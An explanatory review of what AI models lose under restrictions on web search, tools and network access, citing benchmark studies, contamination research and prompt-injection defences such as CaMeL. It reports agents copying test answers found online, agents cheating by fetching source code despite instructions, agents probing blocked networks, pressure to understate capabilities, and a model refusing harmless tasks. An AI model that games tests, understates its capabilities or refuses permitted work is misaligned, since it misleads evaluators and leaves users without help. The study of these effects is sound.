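Those thresholds assume that victims can prove which model hurt them and that the AI company can pay. Proof may be easy when an agent breaks into a named company's computers, but very hard when a model's advice was one of many things that helped someone make a weapon. In a large enough disaster, the damages would exceed everything the AI company owns, so the threat of paying them would deter it less than it should.

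Reputational pressure can change a company's behavior faster than a court can. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls after the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that a leading laboratory will accept a short, costly interruption when an incident is public. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory would accept a restriction that costs money every month and prevents incidents nobody hears about.

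Customers may also be willing to pay for safety, which would reduce the value lost or even turn it into a gain. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that as people give AI more important work, unsafe systems become less useful to them, so they'll spend more on safety. But he warns that markets adapt slowly and technical safety work takes time, while AI moves quickly. Willingness to pay also depends on who would be harmed. A company may accept ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, despite its missing features, because its own data is at stake, but it has much less reason to pay for a model that won't help a stranger attack someone else.

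Under a rule that binds every developer, none loses customers by complying if the others comply too, and violators face a penalty. Kahn responds to the complaint that licensing would hold AI back by noting that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But the penalty must be large enough to deter violations. If every other developer obeyed a ban on web access, one that broke it would regain $60 million in value, might win $90 million in customers, and would suffer $20 million in harm, for a net gain of $130 million. If regulators caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed $520 million to make this unprofitable. For the restriction to stored pages, a $20 million fine would be enough.

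Christiano likewise expects unsafe systems to become much harder to stop as their efficiency advantage grows. If they were only modestly more efficient, rules in the most efficient countries might be enough, and those rules would only have to put unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. If they were many times more efficient, Christiano would be surprised if international politics were strong enough to stop them.

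Current American policy does not meet even the easier case. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the White House framework of August 2026 for testing models before release is voluntary and has drawn criticism from both sides of the debate over regulation. A developer can avoid the burdens of a voluntary scheme by staying out of it, so the scheme does not change the customer term.

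Without a law, developers can still try to agree on restrictions among themselves. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the three companies already use an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models. But each of them gains by stopping the copying, whereas each would lose something under a shared restriction and be tempted to cheat. An agreement among the three also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies they are worried about.

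Anthropic's experience with its own promises supports the competition argument more directly. In 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause development if it judged its models unsafe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, that the original commitments were unilateral and that Anthropic had hoped they would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened. Still, a promise to pause everything burdens a company far more than most limits on information do, so we can infer little from its failure about lighter limits.

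### Where the two views part

People who favour well-aimed restrictions and people who expect competition to undo restrictions could both be right, because the first group mostly has narrow filters in mind and the second has broad limits on access and action. In the invented table, competition undoes the web ban but not the narrow filter. The two groups disagree about the restrictions in between, and that disagreement depends on three questions of fact.

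**How large is the loss on real work?** In the example, a developer acting alone keeps any restriction that costs it less than $20 million a year in value and customers combined. Test scores can't be converted directly into money. A developer might lose no customers over a 15-point fall on trivia questions but many over a small fall in how often its agent finishes long programming jobs. The best evidence would be the loss of capability on real tasks, weighted by how often customers use the system for each one.

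**Does limited access recover most of the loss?** A developer can often choose something between full access and none, such as stored pages, an allowlist or full access for approved users. The useful figure is

share recovered = (score with limited access − score with none) ÷ (score with full access − score with none)

The hypothetical model described earlier answered 60% of questions with web search and 45% without it. If it answered 57% using stored pages, it would recover 12 of the 15 lost points, or 80%. If the share were this high across most kinds of work, the competition argument would be much weaker, because a developer could keep most of the protection while losing only a fifth of the benefit of web search. Stored pages might still be of almost no help to people who need today's news.

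**Does a loss lead developers to remove a restriction?** Even if the answers to the other two questions favour the competition argument, restrictions might still last because of the law, fear of a scandal or the convictions of the people in charge. The evidence is what developers have done. If competition is the cause, they should lift restrictions soonest where the loss is large and a close rival has just released something without them. But a developer may also lift a restriction because it has found a better safeguard, or because the danger turned out to be smaller than it feared. People outside a company don't see the restrictions it considered and rejected because the loss would be too great, so a list of restrictions that lasted will make restrictions look more durable than they are.

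A restriction can also weaken without anyone removing it. Karnofsky, explaining Anthropic's change of policy, wrote that the old commitments had created pressure to understate its models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. If a burdensome limit takes effect only when a model crosses a danger threshold, the people assessing the model have a reason to conclude that it falls below the threshold.

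## What models lose without web search

Removing web search lowers a model's scores slightly on some tests and almost to zero on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, recent Claude models scored five to eight percentage points lower without search and other tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests models on obscure events from the previous 90 days. None of the 11 models tested reached 2% without search, while the best reached 43% with it. Most of the difference between the two tests depends on whether the model already learned the answers in training. Scores with search may also be inflated, because models sometimes find a test's answers online.

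### How a model searches

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, describe a search agent's work as a repeated cycle of reasoning, acting and reading what comes back. A question from Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, shows why one search is rarely enough. It asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a PhD. A model might go about it like this:

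1. **Query.** The model decides what it needs to know first and sends the search engine a few words, perhaps "food science history cultural traditions review".
2. **Results.** The search engine returns a ranked list of web addresses, each with a short extract.
3. **Reading.** The model opens a promising page, in this case a work called *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*, and notes the authors' names.
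4. **Further queries.** It searches for each author to find out where they worked and studied. If nobody fits, it returns to the results or tries other words.
5. **Answer.** Once every clue fits, or the model has used up its allowance of steps, it gives the title, ideally with links to the pages that support it.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, made more than 20 searches per question on this test.

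A model can't learn from training about anything that happened after the developer collected the text. If someone asks about last night's election, a model without web search will either guess or answer that it doesn't have the information. Rare facts may well have been in the training text, but a model learns a fact less reliably when only a few documents mention it.

Without search, the user also loses a page to check the answer against. Tests that mark only the final answer don't measure this loss, since a correct closed-book answer can still be of little use to a lawyer who has to cite a source. But search doesn't guarantee good references. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave o3, another OpenAI model, a set of answers and asked it to search for pages supporting them, some of the addresses it returned didn't exist.

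### Earlier experiments

In 2021, DeepMind researchers built RETRO, a language model that looked up similar passages in a database of two trillion tokens as it predicted text. With this database, RETRO did about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection of texts, even though RETRO had only a twenty-fifth as many parameters.

Mallen and colleagues (2022) asked models about people, places and works of varying popularity. Larger models were more accurate on famous subjects but hardly improved on obscure ones, where retrieval helped most. Retrieval sometimes hurt accuracy on famous subjects, because misleading passages led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without it.

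OpenAI's BrowseComp paper (2025) showed that web access helps a model little if the model can't use it well. The test has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 0.6% without a browser and 1.9% with one. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to browse, scored 51.5%. Someone who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that losing web access lowers a model's score by about one point. Claude Mythos 5 has since reached 88.0%, according to figures that a reader of its *System Card* posted to an online discussion in 2026.

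### Scores with and without search

The same post gives Mythos 5's results on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools. A page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's testing, gives the same comparison for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The table also includes paired scores from Wang and colleagues, who tested the open search agent Tongyi DeepResearch on medical questions, and from *LiveBrowseComp*. The last row comes from *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a test of cryptocurrency analysis. Differences are in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded scores.

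| Test | Model | Without | With | Difference | What the model could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | Tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Search, page reading, code |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 (2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | Web access |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | Search |
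| MedMCQA (medical exams) | Tongyi DeepResearch | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | Search |
| LiveBrowseComp | GPT-5.4 | under 2% | 43.2% | over 41 | Search, page reading, code |
| LiveBrowseComp | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 2% | 41.4% | over 39 | Search, page reading, code |
| LiveBrowseComp | Gemini 3.1 Pro | under 2% | 40.0% | over 38 | Search, page reading, code |
| Cryptocurrency analysis | GPT-5 | 27.5% | 67.4% | 39.9 | 23 tools |

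Some of Mythos Preview's 7.9 points may come from running code or from a longer attempt, rather than from search. The model could also run code, which helps with calculations whether or not there is anything to look up. It could work through up to three million tokens in total, with periodic summaries to save space.

The Humanity's Last Exam rows are thin evidence that search matters less as models learn more, though the idea is plausible. The Grok figures come from another developer with its own set-up. Between the two Claude models, the loss from removing search fell from 7.9 points to 5.5, but each score has a margin of error of about two points on a test of 2,500 questions. Even the smaller loss raises Mythos 5's error rate from 35.5% to 41.0%, which is 15% more wrong answers.

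Many published results don't include scores both with and without tools. Vellum, an AI software company, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which isn't enough to calculate a loss. Taking the missing score from another tester is risky. Vellum puts Claude Fable 5 at 63.8% with tools, while *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 53% from the evaluator Artificial Analysis. The gap of about 11 points doesn't measure the effect of tools, because Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in the second test. If it would have got half of those right, refusals account for more than four points of the gap.

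### Recent and obscure facts

*LiveBrowseComp* uses questions meant to be impossible for any model to answer from memory. They are based on lesser-known events from databases of news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software flaws. Annotators wrote 335 questions that each depended on a fact from the last 90 days. Reviewers then removed any question that could be answered from older pages or that any of three people solved within half an hour.

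The researchers therefore intended scores near zero without search, and these scores don't measure how often users ask such questions. But they do show that a better-trained model is no substitute for search on this material. With search, GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% on the original BrowseComp to 43.2% here, although people with a search engine solved about the same share of both tests, 30% and 31%. The most likely explanation is that training had already given GPT-5.4 some of the information it needed to find for the older test.

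Dai and colleagues selected 178 questions from more than 10,000 that people working in cryptocurrency had asked. Many concern the movement of funds on public blockchains at a stated time. The researchers tested 17 models, first without tools and then with 23 tools, including web search, market data and specialised databases. The models scored between 12% and 28% without tools. GPT-5 scored highest with tools, at 67.4%. Junior human analysts, tested on a tenth of the questions, averaged 80%.

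Code accounted for only 1.5% of the tool calls, so most of the gain must have come from looking things up. General web and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of calls, and the specialised blockchain tools made up 35.6%. Models often searched the web when a database held the exact answer. In one task, they had to find how many tokens a site called Pump.fun had launched in a given month. A single database query would have given the answer, but all 17 models relied on blog posts and social media and got it wrong.

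The comparison also breaks the rule that both scores should come from the same budget. GPT-5 cost about 2 cents a task without tools and 12 cents with them, so five closed-book attempts cost slightly less than one attempt with tools. On its first attempt, GPT-5 solved 28.1% of the tasks closed-book and 70.2% with tools, a gap of 42.1 points. It solved 42.7% in at least one of five closed-book attempts, which narrows the gap to 27.5 points at roughly equal cost, assuming someone could pick out the correct attempt. Taking the most common of the five closed-book answers gave only 27.5% accuracy, so extra attempts are a poor replacement for the missing information.

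### When search adds only delay

Search makes little difference when the model already knows the answer or when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three search agents from Perplexity on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The agents' scores barely changed when the researchers turned search off. Tools also helped only minimally on Dai and colleagues' few general-knowledge tasks.

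In *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026) measured both accuracy and response time. GPT-4o answered questions about historical events either directly or using a plan and tools for searching Wikipedia or a related database. With the plan and tools, its final score rose from 19 correct answers out of 40 (47.5%) to 27 (67.5%), but the time per question rose from about 8 seconds to 317. A historian might accept a five-minute wait for that improvement, but few people would in the middle of a conversation.

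In the other task, models wrote replies that might change someone's mind, using discussions from the forum Reddit. Planning and web search made the models much slower without consistently improving their scores, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 75% in about six seconds without either. The scoring method may partly explain this. The researchers counted a reply as correct if it shared enough words with one that a person had written, so a better-informed argument in different words could have failed.

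A model that could tell when it needs to search would avoid much of the delay. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) first tested a small, 7-billion-parameter model on its own, giving it five attempts at each question. It failed only 3% of a set of school arithmetic problems, but between 57% and 93% of the questions on three tests that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers then trained the model to estimate its chance of success before and after each tool call. On questions it could answer from memory, it used tools 53% less often than a model trained with the best rival method, and was 9.8 points more accurate. Removing search would cause such a model no loss on questions like the arithmetic problems, but a very large loss on questions like those in the Wikipedia tests.

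### Finding the test's answers online

A model with search may score high because it researched the question well or because it found a copy of the test. In the second case, the score overstates how much search helps users, whose questions don't come with published answers.

Han and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, checked whether Perplexity agents retrieved copies of the tests they were taking. The tests were Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, which is a set of short factual questions. They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question when one came from a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. They flagged about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In some cases the agent's written reasoning showed it discarding its own result in favour of the published answer.

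The affected questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15%. The effect on the total score is much smaller because they make up only 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam. Even a drop of 15 percentage points on them would lower the total by about half a point. Turning search off altogether had a far larger effect. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA.

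Test answers also appear on sites other than Hugging Face, so Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before each test came out. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those without search. The drop probably came partly from losing leaked answers on other sites and partly from losing useful newer pages. The date filter also relied on information that many web pages lack. Still, the result suggests that leaks explain only part of what search added.

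The problem can be much worse on older tests. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check whether the pages that Tongyi DeepResearch read contained both a question and its answer. On MedMCQA, whose questions have spread to many exam-preparation sites, the pages contained both for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). The agent answered about 95% of those 507 correctly. If these questions were of average difficulty, the agent would have answered about 72% of them correctly without search. The exposed answers could therefore account for up to 5.4 of the 14.9 percentage points that search added.

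On 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues estimated score inflation at up to 4%. This appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, and its score on those where the search results included no page connected with a test, 20.8%. The estimate seems too high, because only three of the 149 questions had an exposed answer, which could add two points at most. The researchers also found that merely finding a test's web address did not reliably help.

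A model can also find many of a benchmark's answers online without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked sites known to discuss the test, had another Claude model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a site. This could make the score with tools slightly too low, since Mythos Preview might have got some of those questions right without help. Given these precautions, copying probably explains little of the 7.9-point difference.

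### Remembering the test's answers

Training data can distort the comparison in the other direction. If a model has already learned the facts behind a test, its closed-book score will be high and search will look less valuable than it is for new questions.

*LiveBrowseComp* reports large differences of this kind on the original BrowseComp. Each model had four attempts at a question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right.

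| Model | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 points |

The two models performed almost equally well with search, but DeepSeek's would lose far more without it. The researchers attribute such closed-book scores to broad knowledge, which can cover a test's facts even if the model never saw the test. But Chen, Ma and colleagues think OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 may have trained on BrowseComp, because they answered 20% and 26% of the team's questions without search, while most other models answered less than 5%.

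Models also tend to search for what they already believe. On a version of BrowseComp with stored pages, more than half of the queries contained a key name or idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had read. When a search found a page supporting the correct answer, the four models examined used it less than a third of the time. So part of the benefit of search on older tests comes from confirming good guesses, and a model will have fewer good guesses about last month's events.

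Anyone deciding whether to remove search can reduce the first distortion by blocking known copies of the test. Addressing the second requires new questions, which become less useful as new models train on later text.

### Stored pages in place of the live web

A developer can cut a model's live web connection and still let it search a stored collection of documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues built such a collection for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. It contains 100,195 documents, including, for each question, about six that support the answer and 76 that might mislead. They tried several search engines on it and ran every model with two of them. One, called BM25, matches keywords. The other converts the query and the documents into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can find relevant documents that use different words from the query.

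| Model | No search | Stored pages, keyword engine | Stored pages, stronger engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

With live Google search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%. By the formula for the share of the loss that limited access recovers, the keyword engine recovered

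(55.9 − 26.2) ÷ (59.9 − 26.2) = 88%

and the stronger engine 130%. Stored pages with a good search engine did better than the live web.

Claude Opus 4 gained 13 points from stored pages with the keyword search engine and 34 with the stronger one. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when it was given all the supporting documents directly, without a search. A company that replaces live search with a poor search of stored pages may blame the lack of web access for a loss caused by the search engine.

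However, this collection was unusually favourable because the researchers built it around the questions. They began with all 1,266 questions from BrowseComp and dropped 436, mainly because they couldn't copy a page that o3 had cited or couldn't confirm that the pages they had were enough to answer the question. A general collection is built without knowing the questions in advance. It will lack some of the pages needed to answer them and contain many more irrelevant ones, so it would probably recover less than 88%.

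Fixed collections also can't support some types of task. Chen, Ma and colleagues report that their collection doesn't capture interactive pages, changing layouts, multimedia and some PDF files. How well a collection covers news depends on its age. Each question in *LiveBrowseComp* is designed to need a fact that a 90-day-old collection would lack, but a collection copied yesterday could contain all of those facts. Prices, stock levels and traffic change too fast even for daily copies. An outdated price is worse than a missing one if the model presents it as current.

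Live forms are even harder to replace with stored copies. The page that lists the available seats on a flight doesn't exist until someone enters a date and a destination, and a developer can't store the result of every possible request. Booking a seat also requires sending information to the airline, which a stored copy doesn't allow. Tests like BrowseComp-Plus can't measure the loss of live forms because each of their questions has one short, fixed answer.

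A model can still find test answers when its search is limited to a selected collection of sources. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, a search agent that seems to draw on restricted sources such as the medical library PubMed. It found exposed answers for none of 100 MedQA questions, but for 78% of the questions on a test written from PubMed articles.

A model can do even worse with stored pages than with no search. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported a correct answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Six models had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory, but they solved only 6.2% when they searched what was left, because misleading pages drew them away from answers they would otherwise have given. The test was extreme, since a real collection would rarely lack the evidence for every question while keeping so many plausible distractions. But some gaps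 are inevitable, so a developer should test what its model does when the answer isn't in the store, as well as how often it finds one that is.

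## What agents lose without tools or an open network

Besides searching, a coding agent opens and edits files, runs programs and installs software, and a developer can restrict any of these. In recent experiments, coding agents fixed about as many bugs with one general-purpose tool as with a full set. Stopping them from running a project's tests lowered the share of bugs they fixed by only about one percentage point. The losses were often larger when a defence against prompt injection made agents plan their work before reading any outside text. On one set of office and banking tasks, one such defence cut the completion rate from 87% to 73% for one model and from 78% to 38% for another.

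### Three restrictions on a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug in a web application. A model with no tools sees only the code the programmer pastes into the prompt, and it can't test its fix. An agent with some tools but no file editor can still change a file by writing a short script. An agent with all its tools but no network can edit and test the code, but only with the software already on the machine.

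| Restriction | Running tests | Installing packages | Reading current documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | No | No | Only if the user pastes it in |
| Fewer tools | Yes, if it can still run code | Yes, if it can still run code | Yes, if it can still run code or open pages |
| Tools but no network | Yes, if the software is there | Only from local copies | Only from local copies |

As an example of the last row, the task instructions in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) warn the agent that the usual commands for installing Python, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Linux software will all fail.

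Tools can partly make up for missing documentation. If a library has renamed a function since the model's training, an agent without a network can run its code, see the error and find the new name in the library's installed files. A model without tools would give the programmer the broken code.

### One tool in place of many

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave coding agents three different sets of tools. The first was the agent's normal set, with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and for running commands. The second kept the command line and the reading tools but removed the file editors. The third had a single tool that ran Python and command-line code.

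The researchers tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. The agents attempted 93 computing tasks, such as processing data, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. Each agent tried every task three times with each set of tools. The researchers deleted the projects' version histories so that the agents couldn't look up the real fixes, and added the grading tests only after the agents had finished.

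The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Bug fixing | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Bug fixing | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant, and only the two largest cost savings were. Codex saved money on bug fixing because one script could do several look-ups and return only the needed text.

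Claude Code's bug fixing became more expensive, partly because it had to write a script for every edit. But most of the extra cost came from tasks that it failed with at least one set of tools. On the 49 tasks that it solved in at least two of three attempts with every set, the cost gap fell from 14.4% to 4.1%. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that the restriction mainly made hopeless attempts longer. Their conclusion is tentative because neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Customers also pay for failed attempts, so the 14.4% figure better reflects the increase in their bills.

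All three sets let the agent run code, which can read, search and edit files, so the experiment measured the loss of tools that were convenient but duplicated what code could do. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes removing a searchable index of a project's code, which is harder to replace. The agent had a correct file among its first five candidates 84.5% of the time with the index and 44.3% without it. Without the index, the agent spent about as much per attempt but solved fewer tasks, so the cost per solved task rose from $2.30 to $2.84.

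Both results apply only to the agents tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that tools interact, just as restrictions do. An agent with better file search, for example, would probably lose less without the index.

### Coding without running the code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents not to run a project's tests or scripts and didn't install the software that the project needed, so any attempt failed. The agents could still read and edit files and run simple Python commands. On 200 SWE-bench bugs, the share that Claude Code and Codex fixed was on average 1.25 percentage points lower than without the restrictions, which was not a significant difference. On 100 of those bugs, Claude Code fixed 63% with the restrictions and 64% without them, and the restricted runs used 56% fewer tokens and took about half the time.

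Running the code added little because the agents seldom needed it to find the bug. Without running it, they edited a file that needed fixing more than 95% of the time, and in over half of cases they made a single edit and stopped. Passing the tests they chose to run also did not reliably show that a fix was correct. When Claude Code and Codex failed with full access, their fix had passed those tests in 81% to 100% of cases.

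The agents may also have remembered some of the fixes, which were public before anyone put the bugs into a benchmark. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older open model, whose training ended before the release of one of the two sets of bugs. It fixed 10% of the bugs with or without running code. This was only a partial check, because the model could still have learned the fixes from the projects themselves.

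### Models trained to use tools

The obvious way to measure what tools contribute is to take them away and test the same model again. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, show why this can mislead. They studied two small models, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that answer questions about images and can write code to crop a picture or do a calculation. They compared three conditions:

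1. The model used its tools as normal.
2. The same model received an instruction to reason only in text and write no code.
3. A separate model, trained on material from the same source but with no examples of tool use, answered the questions.

A model trained with tools learns to call them at certain points in its reasoning. Without them, it has to work in a way it never practised, so its score may fall even if the tools had provided no useful information. Some of DeepEyesV2's results show the difference.

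| Test | With tools | Tools forbidden | Trained without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench (real-world images) | 41.5% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 52.2% | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.8% | 43.1% | 46.3% |

Forbidding DeepEyesV2 from using tools lowered its TreeBench score by 8.4 points, but the model trained without tools scored slightly higher than DeepEyesV2 did with them. Most of the drop therefore probably came from how DeepEyesV2 was trained. On WeMath, DeepEyesV2 scored 5.3 points higher when it couldn't use tools.

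On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 apparently benefited more from writing code than from the results, perhaps because writing it helped the model work through the chart. Both tool-free scores were nearly five points lower than the score with tools. But when Guo and colleagues kept the model's tool calls and blanked out the results, it still scored 87.1%, compared with 80.2% when they kept the results and deleted the calls.

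Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% were also solved under at least one of the other two conditions, compared with 96% for Thyme. These figures somewhat overstate performance without tools, because a problem counted if either of two attempts succeeded. The third condition is also an imperfect control, because the researchers had to rewrite and filter the training material.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A company that plans to switch off a finished product's tools should test that product with its tools off. A company still deciding how to train a model for restricted use should look at a model trained without tools.

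Some tasks need tools no matter how the model is trained. Without tools, the small model that Kumar and colleagues tested failed 91% of a set of numerical questions about financial tables.

### Tools that get in the way

An extra tool can also make answers worse. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, such as the currency code for the euro. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool available, but only 63.5% when they had a related but useless tool, such as a currency converter.

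The effect varied greatly between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, while Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 99.6% to 100%. Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of cases, so unnecessary calls can't explain most of its errors. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. For example, when it had a weather tool, it failed to identify an anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed and replied that it could only provide weather information.

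Adding a sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but across the models it also reduced tool use in some cases where the tool was needed. None of the six models is among today's best, and two of them barely changed, so the problem may be disappearing. Where it persists, removing an irrelevant tool improves performance. Gwern's proof that an agent can't do worse than a more restricted system doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent can tell when not to use a tool.

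### Closing the network

It is difficult to measure what a coding agent loses without internet access, because an agent with access may look up the solution. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a finished program and its manual and asked them to write a new program that behaved the same way. The agents had up to six hours and no internet access. When the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of language models flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, usually looking up the original source code. The panel's members disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks, so nobody could reliably correct the scores for cheating.

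Closing the network completely also blocks legitimate work, such as installing packages. In pilot runs for *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents with internet access did well but kept finding information about the withheld test problems. The researchers wanted to keep package installation possible, so they turned off the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet. They acknowledge that enforced isolation would have been more robust.

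Agents often try to connect to a network even when access is blocked. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a test of programming inside a video game engine, records 274 failed attempts to connect across 140 runs. The count doesn't measure how many more tasks the agents would have completed with a connection.

Unsolved research problems allow a cleaner comparison because there should be no published solution to copy. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max worked on 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences. Another model judged that it solved five with or without web access, but that web access raised the number with substantial partial progress from 59 to 68. With the network off, switching the software that ran the agent from Claude Code to OpenCode also raised that number from 59 to 68. A developer who closes the network might therefore recover a similar amount by improving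 the rest of the system.

### Planning before reading

An agent cut off from all outside text would be protected from the hidden instructions used in prompt injection, but it could no longer do much of its work. Some defences instead let the agent use outside text but limit what that text can make it do.

Researchers often test defences against hidden instructions on AgentDojo, which simulates office software, a bank, the workplace chat service Slack and a travel agency. It has 97 harmless tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through such instructions. Researchers judge how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness by the share of harmless tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

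CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the strictest designs. Suppose a user asks an agent to find meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that will find the notes, summarise them and send the summary. It never sees the notes themselves.
2. Separate software runs the program and fetches the notes.
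3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. A hidden instruction might spoil the summary, but this model can't send anything.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every action it checks a security policy, which might allow private files to go only to people who already have permission to read them.

The planner has to decide on every step in advance, without reading the documents. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't write the program because it can't read the list. It also needs the format of each tool's output beforehand.

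In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded without CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks without CaMeL | Tasks with CaMeL | Attacks without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% |
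| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

With CaMeL, no more than 0.5% of attacks succeeded against any model. Fable 5's scores are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The two strongest models lost the least, probably because they wrote better plans. They also had the least to gain, since they already resisted nearly all of these attacks, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might do worse against an attacker who adapts to it. But stronger models don't always lose less. On a second test, of maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score by 21 points and GPT-4.1's by 17.

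These figures leave out the tasks lost to security policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), four recent models using CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without a policy, but only 4 to 6 with one. Each model lost more tasks to the policy than it could have lost to the rest of CaMeL's design.

Results for the complete CaMeL system differ widely. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own defence completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. CaMeL's own published scores, reproduced in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), depend heavily on the model. On the travel tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini completed 74.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.4%. *Open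 Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but the later measurements support this only for some models and only without a strict policy.

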